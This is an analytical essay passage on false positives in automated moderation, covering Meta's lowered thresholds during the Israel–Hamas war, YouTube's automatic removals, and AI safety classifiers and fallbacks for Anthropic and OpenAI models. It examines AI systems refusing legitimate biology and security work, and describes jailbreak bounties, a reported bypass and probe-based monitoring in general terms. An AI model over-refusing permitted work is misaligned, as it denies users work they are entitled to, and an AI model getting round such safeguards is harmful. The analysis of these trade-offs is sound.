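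## Content moderation in a crisis: Meta's lowered thresholds and YouTube's automatic removals

In October 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sharply lowered the threshold at which its software hid comments and removed posts about the war between Israel and Hamas. Losing a comment does far less harm than losing a bank account, but the change affected everyone writing from a war zone at a time when few journalists could get in and ordinary users supplied much of the news. YouTube had made similar choices in 2019, when users flooded it with copies of a massacre video, and in 2020, when the pandemic kept its reviewers at home.

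### Which thresholds Meta lowered

Meta's classifiers give a comment or post a confidence score, an estimate of the probability that it breaks a particular rule. If the score reaches the threshold, the software acts without waiting for a person. It can hide a comment by moving it to the bottom of the list, where readers have to click to see it, or remove a post so that nobody can see it.

Hateful comments surged on Instagram after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), by Schechner and colleagues at the Wall Street Journal, reports that Meta's managers tightened the filters, then tightened them again for the Palestinian territories alone when such comments kept coming from there. The first three rows below give the percentages from the Journal's story that Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) quoted in a letter to Meta that December.

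| Threshold | Content | Action | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Comments | Hiding | The usual setting |
| 40% | Comments | Hiding | Part of the Middle East |
| 25% | Comments | Hiding | Users in the Palestinian territories |
| Lowered, figure unpublished | Content under four policies, covering graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying | Removal | Content from Israel and Gaza, in all languages |
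| Lowered, figure unpublished | Borderline and possibly violating content | Exclusion from recommendations | Facebook and Instagram |

The Markup's *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied* (2024) describes the first two percentages as thresholds for hiding posts, but the Journal was writing about comments. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, confirmed that the company had also lowered its thresholds for removal, but gave no figures. Outsiders therefore do not know how confident the software had to be before it took down a photo or video.

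### What a score of 25% means

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match reality, so that a quarter of the comments it scores at 25% break the rules and the rest are harmless. Software that hides comments at a 25% threshold also hides everything with a higher score, so the share of hidden comments that are harmless can be lower than three-quarters. The overall error rate depends on how many comments receive each score.

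Suppose a well-calibrated classifier scores 1,000 comments at 80% or more, averaging 90%. It scores another 2,000 between 40% and 80%, averaging 60%, and another 3,000 between 25% and 40%, averaging 32%. These numbers are invented because Meta has not published the real ones.

| Threshold | Comments hidden | Hateful | Harmless | Harmless share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10% |
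| 40% | 3,000 | 2,100 | 900 | 30% |
| 25% | 6,000 | 3,060 | 2,940 | 49% |

Lowering the threshold from 80% to 40% hides 1,200 more hateful comments and 800 more harmless ones. Lowering it again to 25% is a much worse trade-off, hiding 960 more hateful comments and 2,040 more harmless ones. If a wave of blatant abuse then multiplies the number of highest-scoring comments by ten, the share of hidden comments that are harmless at the 25% threshold drops from 49% to 26%, even though the software hides more harmless comments than before.

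The thresholds also imply how bad one kind of mistake is relative to the other. By Elkan's cut-off, a threshold of 80% makes sense if hiding a harmless comment is four times as bad as leaving a hateful one up. At 40%, leaving the hateful comment up has to be one and a half times as bad as hiding the harmless one, and at 25% three times as bad. Lowering the threshold from 80% to 25% therefore gave a missed violation 12 times its usual weight relative to a wrongly hidden comment. Some increase was reasonable because incitement is more dangerous during a war. But wrongly hiding what people say about a war also does more harm than wrongly hiding their views on a football match, so such a large increase needs an explanation, which Meta has not given publicly.

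### Scores in a surge and in a poorly covered dialect

A calibrated score already accounts for how common hateful comments are, so a surge in them is not in itself a reason to lower the threshold. If the company lowers the threshold for that reason, it counts the surge twice.

Meta's best defence is that its scores were probably out of date. A classifier trained on quieter months will underestimate the probability that a comment is hateful during a surge. Under the correction set out by Saerens and colleagues, if the odds that a comment is hateful have risen sixfold, a comment that scores 40% has a true probability of 80%. Lowering the threshold to 40% would then have kept the usual 80% standard. The 25% threshold would meet that standard only if the odds had risen twelvefold. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, a summary of the Journal's story, mentions a five-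 to tenfold increase in comments from Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories, but doesn't make clear whether this means all comments or only hateful ones. If harmless comments also multiplied, as they surely did, the odds rose by a smaller factor than the number of hateful comments.

The correction also fails when harmless comments change, as they do in a war. People who are grieving, reporting or arguing then use the same words as people making threats. Because harmless comments now resemble hateful ones, the scores become too high, and nine in ten comments scored at 25% may be harmless. The Markup cites the campaign group Human Rights Watch, which found hundreds of cases in which a neutral mention of Hamas triggered Meta's policy on dangerous organisations.

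Language makes the scores even less reliable. After an earlier round of violence in 2021, Meta commissioned an outside audit, which concluded that its Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) quotes this finding. A classifier can be perfectly calibrated for Arabic as a whole and badly wrong for one dialect. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 Arabic comments a 25% chance of breaking the rules, and 250 of them do. If 100 of the comments are in Palestinian Arabic and only ten of those break the rules, the true rate for that dialect is 10%, even though 25% is correct for the whole set.

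Meta acknowledged internally that it had not been using its Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments, because it had too little data for the system to work properly. Lowering a threshold has no effect on comments that no classifier has scored. The Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh told The Intercept that it had received hundreds of examples of incitement in Hebrew since the start of the war. The errors therefore tended towards false positives in Arabic and misses in Hebrew.

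Meta said it used the 25% setting because more comments from the Palestinian territories broke its rules, and it needed a lower threshold there to get the same results as elsewhere. This would give readers in each place similar protection from abuse, but it also makes a harmless comment from Ramallah more likely to disappear than the same comment from Cairo. Some of Meta's Muslim employees objected on an internal forum, and one wrote that the company's words and actions "seem completely opposed", since it had promised to apply its rules equally around the world.

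Both aims are defensible, but no single threshold achieves both when a classifier works better in one place than in another. The accuracy problem still makes Meta's choice harder to defend. If hateful comments in Palestinian Arabic got past the filter partly because the software worked poorly in that dialect, then Palestinian users who had posted nothing hateful bore the consequences of a flaw in Meta's own product when it lowered the threshold.

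Meta also took the gentler step of changing Facebook's default settings to limit who could comment on content from the region. Like closing an airport during a missile alert, this reduces traffic without requiring anyone to tell the hostile from the harmless. It inconveniences everyone, but without implying that any particular user did something wrong.

### The Al-Shifa Hospital video

In the second week of November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video that appeared to show the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. It showed injured and lifeless people, including children, lying on the ground. The caption blamed the Israeli army and tagged human rights and news organisations. Meta's software removed the video under its rules on graphic violence, which ban footage of visible internal organs outside medical settings. The software also rejected the user's appeal,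 because the classifier indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules.

No person looked at the video until the user appealed to the Oversight Board and the Board chose the case. Meta then restored the video. It said it could not tell for certain whether any organs were visible, and that even if they were, the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user was raising awareness of the violence. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023) overturned the original removal. The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but found that safety concerns did not justify erring towards removing graphic content that condemns or draws attention to possible war crimes. It also objected to Meta excluding the restored video from recommendations to adults.

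The Board thought the lower threshold might have contributed to the mistake. That is possible, but the rejected appeal suggests otherwise, because a classifier with high confidence in a violation might well have removed the video under the old threshold too. The lack of human review seems a more certain cause. Sending an appeal back to a classifier for another score does not provide an independent check. Michigan's fraud investigators had the same problem when they worked from the computer's averaged wages.

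A warning screen is content moderation's closest equivalent to a bank's step-up check. It protects people who don't want to see a dead child, and everyone else can view the content with one click. A warning screen is the right response when the author of a graphic video is condemning the violence, but according to the Board, Meta's automated systems did not appear able to choose one on those grounds.

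Meta did soften the penalties by withholding some "strikes", which users normally receive for violations and which can lead to restrictions or suspension if enough accumulate. During the crisis, it withheld them when software removed a video because it matched one that specialist staff had already judged to break the rules. The Board welcomed this but considered it insufficient because users still could not share the video. The exemption the Board described covered only these matched videos, so it did not necessarily protect someone whose post a classifier had misjudged.

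The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* (2023), decided at the same time, concerned such a match, and the software had identified the video correctly. The video showed a woman begging Hamas kidnappers for her life, and the user who posted it to Facebook wanted people to understand the horror of the attack. Meta had banned all such footage, partly because Hamas might use it as propaganda. Within weeks, people's reasons for posting had changed, and the victims' families were sharing the same videos to plead for the hostages. Meta made an exception around 20 October for accounts on a special review list, but did not extend it to everyone until 16 November because it was unsure whether it had enough reviewers. The Board supported the original ban but said Meta should have changed it sooner.

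An emergency setting without an expiry date can easily stay in place after the original reason for it has passed. Meta told the Board that the lower thresholds were temporary, but by 11 December, more than nine weeks after the attack, it had not returned them to their usual levels. The Board noted that conditions in Gaza by then differed from those of early October, when terrorists were using social media to broadcast their atrocities.

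### Counting mistakes from complaints

Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) is the largest collection of individual complaints from this period. The group asked in English, Arabic and Hebrew for examples from every viewpoint. It examined 1,285 reports and kept 1,050 in which it judged that Meta had wrongly suppressed peaceful content. In all but one of these, the content supported the Palestinians. Human Rights Watch cautions that this split does not necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship.

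The cases Human Rights Watch collected are not a representative sample, because people who follow the organization, or who had already heard about the suppression of Palestinian content, were more likely to send one in. The 1,050 mistakes also can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate, because the number of harmless posts about the war that stayed up is unknown. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that Meta leaves up a significant amount of pro-Palestinian content.

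The cases are also poor evidence about the lowered thresholds. Most of the content was in English and came from more than 60 countries, whereas the lower thresholds for hiding and removal applied only to the region. Many of the mistakes must have had other causes, such as Meta's broad ban on praising or supporting groups it considers dangerous. The report is much better evidence that wrongful removals were common enough for hundreds to be found, and that users often could not correct them. The appeal mechanism did not work in more than 300 cases.

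The Markup ran a controlled test in early 2024. Its reporters used new accounts to post ordinary pictures and 19 photographs of tanks, soldiers and ruined buildings, none showing casualties, under a hashtag they had invented. Over the next week, only six of the war photographs appeared on the hashtag's page, compared with more than 95% of the other posts. Instagram did not notify any of the accounts. This is stronger evidence than complaints because the reporters chose what to post and knew it was harmless, although the accounts were new and the sample was small. The test cannot show whether the lowered thresholds were responsible, and Meta declined to explain the result.

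A user who does not know about a restriction cannot appeal it. Meta told Human Rights Watch that users outside the EU could not appeal when it reduced the reach of their content. The company learns little from mistakes that users never see, just as a bank learns little from its wrong refusals.

### The surge and the shortage of reviewers

Meta removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 pieces of content in the first three days after the attack, UPI (2023) reported. The content was in Hebrew and Arabic, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Meta ramping up efforts to remove posts containing violence, misinformation* (2023). At one minute each, reviewing these pieces would have taken about 550 people working full days for all three days, not counting the time spent checking content that proved harmless. No company can find hundreds of extra reviewers with the right languages overnight. Meta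 told Human Rights Watch that during conflicts it "may not always be able to review everything". It publicly admitted that it would remove some harmless content by mistake, and denied deliberately suppressing any group.

This is a good defence of the first few days. Meta faced a real saturation attack, and some of the material came from killers who wanted an audience. The defence weakens with each week, because Meta could hire and reassign people and had known since the 2022 audit that its Arabic tools were weak. Meta was also under pressure from only one side at first. Within days of the Hamas attack, a European commissioner told it to be "very vigilant" about illegal content, and no official of similar rank seems to have warned it about removing too much. Robert Gorwa, who studies content moderation, told The Markup that platforms get "publicly roasted less for over-removal than under-removal".

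### YouTube after Christchurch and during the pandemic

In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the killings live on Facebook. Copies soon reached YouTube at a rate of about one a second, its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said in KETR's *YouTube's Chief Product Officer On How The Company Responded To Mosque Shootings* (2019). Users cut, resized and watermarked the video, so software could not just look for exact copies. After a few hours, YouTube stopped sending flagged videos to human reviewers and removed them all automatically. It also switched off several search functions, according to The Independent. YouTube took down tens of thousands of versions of the video.

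Mohan knew that this would catch legitimate news reports, and expected news organisations to appeal. The choice was sound because YouTube was looking for variants of one video, and most of the uploads that resembled it in those hours were probably copies. Removing a news report until its owner appeals is also a modest harm compared with thousands of people watching a massacre that the killer filmed for them to see.

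During the pandemic, YouTube had far fewer people to check what its software flagged, though the number of harmful videos had not suddenly multiplied. The company's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that it could either remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, or let the software remove more on its own. YouTube chose the second option and accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

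| YouTube in 2020 | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | Less than half the next quarter's total | About 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos restored | About 41,000 | About 161,000 |

The total of 11.4 million comes from International Business Times' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos* (2020), and the exact numbers of appeals come from MyJoyOnline. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives the number of videos restored in the second quarter. The number restored in the first quarter is one-fourth of that quarter's appeals.

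The 161,000 restored videos were 1.4% of those removed, so the error rate was at least 1.4%. The 50% success rate on appeal can't be applied to all removals, just as the success rate of California's benefit appeals couldn't be applied to all disqualified claims. Users appealed against just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but the share of appeals that succeeded doubled, so the software's decisions very probably became less accurate.

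YouTube probably removed well over 161,000 innocent videos. It says that each quarter its reviewers normally clear millions of videos that the software has flagged. If the software removed even a tenth of those without review, it made hundreds of thousands of mistakes.

YouTube did more than it might have to limit the harm from mistaken removals. It mostly gave no strikes for videos that no person had reviewed, added staff to handle appeals, and published the results. It later brought human moderators back, as YouGov noted. Its decision still seems too broad outside the most dangerous categories. There was no surge of harmful videos to stop, so the main reason for removing doubtful ones was that nobody had time to watch them, which is weak grounds for assuming that a video breaks the rules. The case was much stronger for child safety, although even those removals included dares and challenges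 posted innocently.

### Meta's reversal in 2025

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a move in the other direction. Automatic filters would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, and Meta would wait for a user's report before acting on lesser ones. Meta would also require "much higher confidence" before the filters removed anything. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" as a result.

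Meta estimates how much of what people view breaks its rules, a measure it calls prevalence. For violent and graphic content on Facebook, prevalence has roughly tripled.

| Period | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | More such content shared, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
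| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The new policy accounts for only part of the increase. Prevalence depends on how much violent material people post as well as how much Meta misses, and part of the rise came from a change in measurement. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes some of the early increase to the effort to reduce mistakes, and the next quarter's report again links a rise to the company's own changes. When Meta adjusted its detection software at the end of 2025, prevalence fell by about a fifth in a single quarter, so the software's settings also affect prevalence.

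As for the benefits, Meta said it had halved its enforcement mistakes, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction in the United States at more than 75%. Social Media Today correctly objected that a company that removes less will make fewer wrongful removals whether or not its judgement improves. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is a better test because it accounts for the number of removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide precision figures, which were more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. By mid-2026 the averages were about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

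Instagram therefore seems to have improved somewhat since late 2025. The effect of the January policy is less clear, because Meta published no worldwide precision figures from before it and relaxed some of its hate speech rules at the same time, which changes what counts as a mistake. About one removal in 11 or 12 is still wrong. Meta also says that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of everything people post, but people post hundreds of billions of items each quarter. For 200 billion items, 0.1% would be 200 million mistakes.

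Outside groups disagree about whether the change was worth it. The digital rights group EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that automatic flagging had caused many mistakes, and hoped the company would relax its restrictions evenly, not only for disputed topics in US politics. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that Meta could stop enforcing its rules in 97% of key areas, a forecast based on the policy's wording before any results existed. The ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, reported in *How Meta's Content Moderation Practices Risk Turning Instagram into a Hub* a dramatic increase in antisemitism and extremism on Meta's platforms, at least for certain populations.

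Separating severe violations from lesser ones follows the decision rule, since missing a murder threat does much more harm than missing an insult. User reports also add evidence that the classifier did not have. But someone has to see the abuse before reporting it, and with bullying that person is often the victim. The new policy therefore shifts part of the harm from people whose harmless posts Meta used to remove to the targets of abuse.

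Meta's worldwide averages could also hide another case like the 25% setting. If one territory accounted for 1% of all removals and half of those were wrong, a global precision of 91% would fall by only about 0.4 percentage points. Publishing precision by language and region, with separate figures for periods of lowered thresholds, would make such a failure visible.

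## AI safeguards built for determined attackers and applied to everyone

In early 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tested a filter meant to stop a chatbot from helping anyone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people to try to get past it and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the filter also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot, where almost everyone asks about something harmless.

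AI companies have since made these filters far more precise but still tune them against persistent attackers. The remaining mistakes mainly affect people whose work resembles an attack, much as Meta's mistakes mainly affected people writing about a war.

### How the classifiers screen a conversation

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but some users get around that training with prompts called "jailbreaks". So the companies add classifiers, usually smaller AI systems, that check the user's request and the model's answer as the model writes it. The classifiers score the text for danger, and if a score passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer.

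*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains classifiers to tell harmful text from harmless text. Staff write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics. It might permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model then writes sample requests and answers for each topic, and the classifier learns from these.

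An attacker can rephrase a request and try again, which pushes companies towards strict settings. If a classifier catches 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A student whose question about toxins is refused will probably give up after one or two tries.

### Refusals on live traffic

The 44% prototype was designed to resist attacks above all else. An improved version, with a much longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds, wrongly refused about 1.74% of live traffic. It also did better than the prototype against a sample of the testers' earlier attempts, although the testers never had a chance to attack it directly. Most of the prototype's refusals therefore seem to have added no protection.

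The paper's headline figure, 0.38%, comes from a version that covered only chemical weapons. In 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, that version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic described the increase as not statistically significant. The margin of error was therefore at least as large as the increase, so the true effect could have been zero, but it could also have been twice as big.

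*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports refusal rates on live traffic for four later systems. The newest ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a "shadow deployment", in which classifiers score real requests without affecting the answers.

| System | What Anthropic counted | Rate | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | Traffic refused | about 44% | 440,000 |
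| Improved version, 2025 | Traffic wrongly refused | about 1.74% | 17,400 |
| Chemical-weapons version, 2025 | Extra conversations refused | 0.38 points | 3,800 |
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | Requests refused | 0.073% | 730 |
| One classifier that reads both together | Requests refused | 0.038% | 380 |
| Two-stage screening, early design | Requests refused | 0.036% | 360 |
| Two-stage screening, production design | Requests refused | 0.050% | 500 |

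Most of these rates include some correct refusals, so they are upper limits on the rate of wrong ones. The true rates are probably only slightly lower. If one request in 100,000 came from someone seeking a weapon, and the production design refused all of those requests, 490 of its 500 refusals per million requests would still be wrong.

The new system refuses 0.05% of requests, about a third fewer than the older design's 0.073%, according to a table by Cunningham and colleagues. This is a fairer comparison than the one they draw with the earlier figure of 0.38%, which suggests a drop of 87%. The 0.38% was an increase over an unguarded model, and it was counted in conversations rather than requests. The new system still refuses 140 more requests per million than the early two-stage design. Anthropic accepted that increase in return for a cheaper system that proved harder to get past.

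Anthropic took a much more cautious approach with Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 is far better than earlier models at biology and at finding flaws in software. Its classifiers cover most questions about biology and chemistry, as well as cyberattacks and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they detect such a request, a less capable model answers it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in less than 5% of sessions.

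A session can contain many requests, so this figure can't be compared directly with the others. If sessions averaged 20 requests and the classifiers caught one request in each affected session, 5% of sessions would amount to 2,500 requests per million. That is still five times the rate of the production design above, largely because Fable 5's classifiers have a much broader scope.

### Why test sets give different answers

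Developers usually set thresholds using sample requests, before they see any live traffic. In 2025 Sharma and colleagues chose the settings that caught the most attacks while staying within three limits on wrongful refusals. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the classifiers could wrongly refuse up to 5% of single requests. In longer conversations they could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate. The limit on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look suspicious, was 5 percentage points.

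Refusal limits set on test data only roughly predict refusal rates on live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse exactly 0.1% of requests in the WildChat test set, or 1,000 per million. On live traffic, one refused 730 per million, almost twice the other's 380.

Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) measures false positives separately on requests that tend to set off classifiers needlessly, on "hard negatives" (harmless requests that are difficult to tell from harmful ones), and on long samples of random traffic. The researchers kept the random traffic out of training and tuning, so the results on it show how the classifier handles material it wasn't adjusted to fit.

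Anthropic sells the same model under two names, which allows another kind of test. Fable has strong safeguards for general users, and Mythos has looser ones for vetted customers. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks. Allowing for some random variation, the safeguards reduced completed tasks by about 51,000 per million. For the next version, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable on a test of scientific work. That gap of 7,000 tasks per million is too small to distinguish from chance. Both gaps depend on the mix of tasks that the test designers chose, so neither shows how often the safeguards refuse ordinary users.

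### Who bears the errors

An average of 500 refusals per million requests is negligible for most people, but refusals aren't spread evenly. Suppose biologists and chemists make 5,000 of every million requests and receive 300 of the 500 refusals. Their refusal rate is then 6%, and everyone else's is 0.02%. In their main results, Sharma and colleagues describe the rise in false positives as "more noticeable" for chemistry questions, which confirms the pattern, but they don't give a number. If one in 200 of the 5,000 conversations they randomly sampled was about chemistry, the sample contained only 25 chemistry conversations, too few to measure the difference reliably.

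Biology is a particularly hard case because legitimate research can require the same steps as making a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to prevent. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxic parts of snake venom. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology requests, including those from people who wanted help understanding a lab result. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers.

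Security researchers look for flaws in software to fix them, and their requests can match an attacker's word for word. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has warned that while it calibrates its monitors, they may affect developers and security professionals. Its *Cyber Safety* documentation adds that the monitors "may occasionally" flag work unrelated to security, which could mean one request in 50 or one in 50,000.

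OpenAI's penalties can also build up. A developer's guide, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), explains that a flagged request goes to an older model, and that repeated flags can send all of the account's requests there until the user gets verified or the restriction lapses. Repeated flags are good evidence against a random user but poor evidence against a security professional, whose ordinary work draws more false flags. Someone who makes 800 requests a month, each with a 0.05% chance of a false flag, will usually get none. A security tester who makes as many requests, each with a 1% chance, will get about eight.

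These mistakes are as hard to count as a bank's wrong refusals, and a company learns about them mainly from complaints. OpenAI shows users when it has switched models and lets them report an error. Anthropic at first hid some of Fable 5's safeguards. The review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's explanation that attackers cannot probe a hidden safeguard, so it can be narrower and cause "very few false positives". Anthropic then apologised, made the safeguards visible and warned that this would cause more false positives for a while. The apology was right, because nobody outside the company could have checked its claim about false positives.

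### A second, more careful classifier

Anthropic's production design works like a bank's step-up check, except that the user never notices it. A "probe", a classifier that uses very little compute, monitors the main model's internal signals while the model writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic, or 55,000 requests per million, to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores and refuses 500 of those requests. If it refused every request the probe flagged, it would refuse 110 times as many.

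This works partly because the probe draws on the main model's internal processing, while the larger classifier reads the text of the conversation. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores agreed less closely with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, and that pairing the probe with a text classifier gave better results.

Google's researchers tested a similar arrangement for Gemini, with a low-compute probe as the first stage and a language model that uses more compute as the second. However good the second stage is, its only input is the conversation, so it cannot determine whether the person asking how a virus enters a cell works at a vaccine company.

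### Passing the request to a weaker model

With Fable 5, Anthropic mostly replaced refusals with a "fallback", an answer from one of its less capable Opus models, and told users when this happened. Under the decision rule, if a fallback does a tenth of the harm of a refusal, the company can act on evidence a tenth as strong.

A company also has less reason to avoid mistakes that do it little harm, as with the border laser that costs $3 a shot. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) openly describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks despite knowing they are likely benign, and says the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

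How much a user loses in a fallback depends on the gap between the two models, which can change quickly. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5, with its safeguards on, scored 24.7%, so a scientist whose question went to Opus 5 in August may have lost very little. Fable 5.1 then scored 52.6%. After that, the same fallback gave the scientist a model that completed little more than half as many tasks as Fable 5.1, even if the classifier made no more mistakes than before.

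Anthropic has narrowed its safeguards since the launch. In August it rewrote the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. These changes reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. In September it reported that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards.

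Both percentages reflect more than accuracy. The September announcement defines the 85% reduction more narrowly than the August one did, limiting it to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus, so the professionals gained least. Part of the 60% came from Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws. Requests that the company used to forbid but now permits no longer count as interventions, even if the classifier is no more accurate.

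Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, which reports the model's safety tests, says the model's safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic kept a wide margin because the new model is more capable at cyberattacks. That is a sound reason to lower the threshold for triggering safeguards, since a more capable model makes each missed attack more harmful, even if attackers are no more common.

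### Verified access for professionals

A company can verify facts about a user that a classifier cannot get from the text, such as whether the user works in security. If misuse is ten times rarer among verified security staff than among other people who ask the same questions, then under the decision rule the company needs evidence about ten times as strong before refusing a verified staff member.

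In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets access. OpenAI says vetted defenders face fewer classifier refusals when doing authorised security work, but it still restricts requests that could cause real harm.

Anthropic has separate programmes for security and the life sciences. When it released Fable 5 in June, it expected to admit some life sciences researchers within weeks. By August it had enrolled the first participants, but other biologists and chemists could still use only Opus models for their research. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. By November the company had expanded both programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos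 5.2* (2026), and professionals in both fields can now apply to use its newest model.

There is little public evidence of how well these programmes work. The useful figures would be the rates of wrongful refusal and misuse among verified users, and the number of honest applicants turned away. A student or a volunteer who fixes free software may have no institution to vouch for them, and so may stay under the stricter settings.

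Verification also doesn't prove good intentions. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. These scientists might have passed a check of their qualifications. Anthropic partly allows for this by keeping its other safeguards in place for verified users and, by default, storing their Mythos conversations for 30 days so it can look for misuse.

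### How much caution is worth

The argument for broad safeguards is strongest in biology. Anthropic's assessments indicate that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that they could not find elsewhere, and a single successful attack could kill a great many people. The five cases add some support. Campbell's (2026) headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, is firmer about the scientists' work than Gounder's "could have supported", but the requests were worth stopping even on the milder reading. The cases don't show how common such requests are, because nobody has published how many harmless biology conversations took place alongside them.

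A rough calculation shows how much inconvenience such a risk can justify. Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day, a wider safety margin wrongly blocks an extra 0.1% of them, and each affected user loses five minutes. Over a year, users would lose about 350 years in total. If an attack would kill 10,000 people who each had 40 years to live, the margin is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by more than about 1 in 1,150.

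A better argument against over-refusal than wasted minutes is that it can delay research. If the margin delays by one week a treatment that would save 500 lives a year, about ten more people die, losing nearly 400 years of life between them. One such delay outweighs all the annoyance in the example. Harm to research is also much harder to observe than blocked requests, so a company that looks only at its average refusal rate will tend to underestimate it.

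Anthropic says that without a very broad biology classifier, it would have had to delay Fable 5 by weeks or months. This is a good defence of the launch, since a delay would have denied everyone the model, and biologists could still use Opus. It is a weaker defence of flagging school biology and routine medical questions, whose answers would give an attacker almost nothing. Anthropic removed most of those errors in two months, largely by describing harmless uses more carefully, and it could have done some of that work before the launch.

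The case for such a wide margin is weaker in cybersecurity. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model for more than two weeks. Anthropic's tests then showed that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic nevertheless trained a stricter classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

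An attacker who could get the same help from Kimi lost very little when Fable 5 refused, so the stricter classifier prevented little harm directly. It may still have been necessary to satisfy the government and restore users' access to the model. By September, Anthropic was allowing Fable 5.1 to search for software flaws, while still routing requests for attack code to Opus. That seems a better restriction, because defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them, and a refusal may send them to another company's model.

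## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In most of the cases, people or software prepared for an attack encountered largely harmless traffic and treated unclear evidence as hostile. The consequences differ greatly. An AI filter that blocks a harmless question usually wastes a few minutes of someone's time, while a missile crew that misjudges an airliner can kill everyone on board.

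| Case | Threat prepared for | Traffic met | Time to decide | Can the harm be undone? | Who bears a false positive | When the operator learns of it | Setting later reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Massed Soviet attack | Airliners, Iranian military aircraft | Under 4 minutes | No | Passengers and crew | Soon after | Yes, the standing order |
| Patriot, 2003 | Heavy missile attack | 4,000 friendly flights per missile | About a minute or less | No | Friendly aircrew | Soon after | Yes, the Air Force took over firing decisions |
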